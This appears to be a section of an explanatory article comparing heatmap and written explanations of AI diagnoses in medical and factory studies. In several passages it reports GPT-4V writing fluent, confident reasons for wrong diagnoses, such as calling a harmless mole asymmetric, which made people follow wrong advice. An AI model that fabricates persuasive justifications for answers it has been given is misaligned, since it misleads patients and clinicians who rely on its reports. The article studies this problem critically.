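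The radiologists saw the same images in both rounds, and the round with heatmaps always came second. A second look would catch some errors by itself. Suppose that each error was a random lapse, that a second look was just as accurate as the first, and that the radiologists kept the right answer whenever either look produced it. The chance of being wrong both times would then be:

0.033 × 0.033 = 0.0011

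That gives an accuracy of 99.9%, exactly the reported result, without any contribution from the heatmaps. In practice, looking twice would probably achieve less than this, though the design gives no way to measure how much less. Real errors aren't independent, because a nodule that is hard to see the first time is usually hard to see the second time.

The study also lacked a condition in which radiologists saw the AI's answer without a heatmap. The model's test accuracy was about 99%, so radiologists who could tell its answer from the display would have improved by copying it. A heatmap can reveal an unstated answer, since a bright spot over a nodule suggests "cancer".

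The head CT trial avoided both problems by randomising the order and including a prediction-only session. If Nady and colleagues had randomised the order, any benefit from looking twice would have applied equally to both conditions.

Better studies can have the second weakness too. Novak (2026) tested whether AI that marks the location of abnormalities helps clinicians who aren't radiologists read head CT scans, and found that their sensitivity was higher but their specificity lower with the AI than without it. This result helps an emergency department decide whether to buy the whole product, but it can't show what the marks contributed, because no group saw the AI's findings without them.

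## Heatmaps compared with written explanations

A marked region shows where to look, as in the head CT trial, but a sentence can also give the reason for looking there, which makes text the main alternative to heatmaps. An inspector who reads "The capacitor at the top left is backwards" knows what to check, and a sentence about a mole can mention its uneven border.

Current AI models write fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. A developer can give a language model an image and a classifier's diagnosis and ask for reasons. The language model doesn't need access to the classifier's calculations, so its reasons may have nothing to do with how the classifier reached the diagnosis. Heatmaps can also misrepresent how the classifier worked, but a bad heatmap sometimes looks odd, for instance when it marks the edge of the picture.

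### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares heatmaps with written explanations in two experiments, one with lay people and one with doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four aids. Score-only AI gave a prediction and a confidence level. The other three aids added either a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

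Some participants answered alone, then saw the AI's output and answered again. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each aid.

| Change in accuracy | Score only | Heatmap | Similar images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

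Text made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the score alone, a statistically significant difference. With heatmaps the gap was 24.8 points, so heatmaps barely changed how people used the prediction. That fits Müller's conclusion that heatmaps help when the hard part of a task is knowing where to look, since a mole is usually easy to find in a photograph.

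Text still gave the best average result because the AI was usually right. Compared with the score alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share p of the images, text comes out ahead when:

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), or p > 0.58

The AI in this experiment was right 83% of the time. Average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. Nearly all the improvement with AI help came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

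The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to briefly list only the reasons it was certain of. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by writing, "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely described features that were absent. More often, the texts used standard warning signs to describe features that were only partly present or hard to see. Checking each sentence for outright falsehoods would therefore have missed much of the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made the texts sound more confident. They collected the lay people's answers in spring 2024, and newer models may write more accurate explanations, more persuasive ones, or both.

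Lay people also seemed worse at recognising a poor text explanation than a poor heatmap. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 11 points more with text than with a heatmap. When the AI was wrong but the explanation had a good rating, they lost 12 points more with text. Xu and colleagues suggest that users must interpret a heatmap themselves, whereas a text gives them a complete story. A phrase such as "irregular border" may change how someone sees an ambiguous edge.

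### What the physicians' results show

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Ten of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the AI was right on eight of those ten. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and any of their diagnoses was correct 16.1% of the time.

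Published accounts of their results conflict. The preprint's abstract describes the physicians as "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy". Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best when shown only a prediction, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) repeats this. The preprint's detailed results don't fully support either description.

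| Percentage points | Score only | Heatmap | Similar images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, first diagnosis | 25.8 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| Gain in accuracy, any of three diagnoses | 45.0 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 36.9 |
| Change when AI right minus change when AI wrong, first diagnosis | 34.9 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 22.1 |

The physicians benefited when the AI was right. Wrong advice changed the accuracy of their first diagnosis by about two points at most, so the last row is roughly the gain from correct advice. As the abstract implies, wrong advice didn't help them, but it didn't measurably harm them either.

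The press accounts are correct that physicians' first diagnoses improved most with the score alone. But text did only 8.1 points worse than the score, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. When all three diagnoses are counted, the heatmap group improved most. Each group had only about 19 people, because the experiment divided 153 physicians among four aids and two orders of presentation. The AI's answer clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that any of the explanations made it more or less useful overall.

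In one narrower comparison, limited to cases where the AI was right and the dermatologists had rated the explanation highly, physicians gained 60 points more with a heatmap than with text. A difference this large deserves caution, especially because the confidence interval runs from 29 to 91 points.

The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is also less impressive than it sounds. If they would have been right on only 11.5% of those images without the advice, their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy.

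The physicians also didn't use much of the AI's good advice. Someone who copied its answer every time would have been right on 80% of the images of the four main diseases. With AI help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right on about 33%, and their list of three diagnoses included the right one on about 60%. Many apparently added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. A cautious doctor might reasonably do that, but it's under-reliance if the first diagnosis determines the treatment.

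Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same task to see whether experience mattered. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

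Text did have one clear advantage for the physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with text, compared with 0.084 without AI. This could help because a doctor who recognises a doubtful diagnosis can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Whether to show the AI's answer first

Both experiments also varied when people saw the AI's output. Some answered before seeing it, as described above, and others saw it from the start. The second group then reconsidered each answer with the output hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

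According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's output first led to worse results when the AI was wrong, but the detailed results are weaker. Final accuracy over all images differed between the two orders by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

The main evidence for harm is a rise in the share of people the researchers call deferential, who answered correctly only on images where the AI was also correct. Showing the AI first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who received text. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

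This measure can also confuse deference with lack of skill. Suppose someone ignores the AI completely and judges two images on which it is wrong. If they have the physicians' unaided accuracy of 11.5%, the chance that they get both wrong is:

0.885 × 0.885 = 0.78

If they get any other image right, they count as deferential, even though they never looked at the AI's answer. For someone with the lay people's accuracy of 69.7%, the chance of getting both wrong is only 9%. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse before seeing the AI. Being less skilled may have led them to defer, but it may also have caused some people to be counted as deferential when they weren't.

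Zewe describes a design in which users commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests others to consider. Kunar's mammogram experiment provides better evidence for this, because students missed fewer cancers if they had to answer before seeing the box. Xu's participants took a second look without the AI, which may have reduced the difference between the two orders. Most hospital software doesn't hide its output halfway through a case, so the order might matter more in ordinary use.

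### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

The chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues is a better test of whether text misleads people with medical training. Its 85 participants, most of them not radiologists, judged whether the AI's suggested finding was present, so accepting a wrong suggestion always counted as an error.

Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four aids: a suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. The order varied at random. The researchers told participants that they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. It was right on 70% of the images. The text came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it used radiologists' phrasing, including their usual hedges.

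| | No explanation | Heatmap | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 14.4% | 6.7% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| Time per X-ray | 36.0 s | 39.6 s | 42.8 s | 43.1 s |

Participants liked the text explanations and disliked the heatmaps. They judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Across all the images, however, none of the aids led to significantly better decisions than the others.

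Opposite differences cancelled out in the average. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the text supporting a wrong suggestion contained a lot of correct clinical information, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had no explanation. But when the AI was right and its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap. Text evidently encouraged agreement with the AI in both situations, as it did among Xu's lay people.

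With heatmaps, participants' accuracy depended more on whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. A sensible heatmap beside a correct suggestion helped, as did an odd one beside a wrong suggestion. When the two didn't match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. So participants used the heatmaps to judge the AI, as their designers intend, but the heatmaps sometimes misled them.

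When the explanation matched the advice, accuracy with both text and a heatmap was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone. This may be because readers can check each explanation against the other. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap marks the right shoulder, the reader has reason to doubt the AI even before working out which explanation is wrong.

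A hospital can't choose to show only matching explanations, though, because nobody knows in advance whether the advice is right. The researchers also chose cases so that good, mediocre and poor explanations were all well represented, and a commercial product might have a different mix. The study supports showing a heatmap beside text rather than text alone, because the combination reduced over-reliance and took almost no extra time. It gives much less support for adding both to a plain suggestion, because participants who saw only the suggestion were about as accurate overall and spent seven seconds less per X-ray.

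The results also suggest that medical training does not fully protect people from persuasive text. Kayser's participants had training and still followed wrong advice more often with text. Xu's physicians may have been more resistant because they had more clinical experience, or they may only have seemed so because their task was so hard.

### Dermatologists who saw both

Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma somewhat more accurately when an AI prediction came with text and marked image regions than when it came alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists, whose average balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanations added.

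The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant but small. When they had the explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 showed no change. Some of that variation is probably luck, as with the clinicians in Nicolson's ultrasound study. If the phase with explanations always came second, practice could account for part of the gain.

The system was designed to give the reasons a dermatologist would. The group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes explanations that combine text with image regions and reports that these agreed strongly with dermatologists' own. This may be why the result is more favourable than Xu's. GPT-4V justified whatever diagnosis it was given, whereas this system names a feature and marks its location, so a specialist can check both against the lesion.

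The dermatologists saw the text and the region together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Their ratings of confidence and trust also rose in the earlier study, so dermatologists might welcome such a system. But in Kayser's experiment, people strongly preferred text and didn't make better decisions with it.

### Naming the defect in a factory

Factory software can restrict an explanation to a fixed vocabulary instead of letting a language model write freely. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a detector called CONVAD that works this way. It first scores a product photograph on a list of descriptions, called concepts. For a hazelnut, these include "hole", "visible ink" and "uneven tone". The detector then multiplies each concept's score by a learned weight and adds up the results:

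contribution of a concept = weight × concept score

In an invented example, a total above zero means that the hazelnut is defective.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Uneven tone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intact shell | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The total is 2.5, so the detector rejects the hazelnut and lists "hole" as the main reason. If an inspector sees that the supposed hole is only a speck of dirt, they can correct that concept, and the software replaces its score with a low one, say −1. The contribution becomes −1.5 and the total becomes −2, so the hazelnut passes. With an ordinary heatmap, the inspector can accept or overrule the result but can't correct the reason for it.

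The concept list is more closely tied to the decision than GPT-4V's texts, because the detector calculates its score from those concepts. But a concept's name may not describe what the network has learned. For example, a score labelled "hole" could be high for any dark spot. The concept labels for the training images also came from an AI model, which was 91.3% accurate on 400 hand-labelled images.

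CONVAD also draws a heatmap, using a second network that learns to imitate the first one's internal features on faultless products. The heatmap is bright where the imitation fails. The second network also produces an anomaly score, which the software merges with the score from the concepts. The list of concepts therefore explains only part of the final result, and the heatmap doesn't show where the network found each concept. The heatmap could mark a scratch while "uneven tone" is the main reason on the list.

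On MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs, CONVAD reached an AUROC of up to 0.97, close to that of ordinary anomaly detectors. Its developers also ran a user study with 582 responses. Participants rated CONVAD's explanations effective in 73.5% of cases and misleading in 3.1%, compared with 60.7% and 11.7% for Anomaly-OV, which uses a vision-language model to write its explanations.

These are ratings of explanations, so they don't show whether inspectors would reject more defective products or fewer good ones. Because they compare one kind of text with another, they also don't show whether either is better than a heatmap alone.

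Stropeni and colleagues also object to using general-purpose language models in factories because such a model may call something a defect if it looks unusual in everyday life, even when every product on the line has it. If the process is meant to leave all the hazelnuts in a batch slightly discoloured, a detector trained on that factory's good products will treat the colour as normal.

A factory could also keep the heatmap and have a language model write an explanation of it, but a fluent explanation could make a misplaced highlight more misleading. If the heatmap marks an intact capacitor, the text may give a plausible reason to suspect it, and the inspector may spend longer on the wrong part. Researchers could test this by giving inspectors faulty boards with misplaced highlights and counting how many they approve with and without the text.
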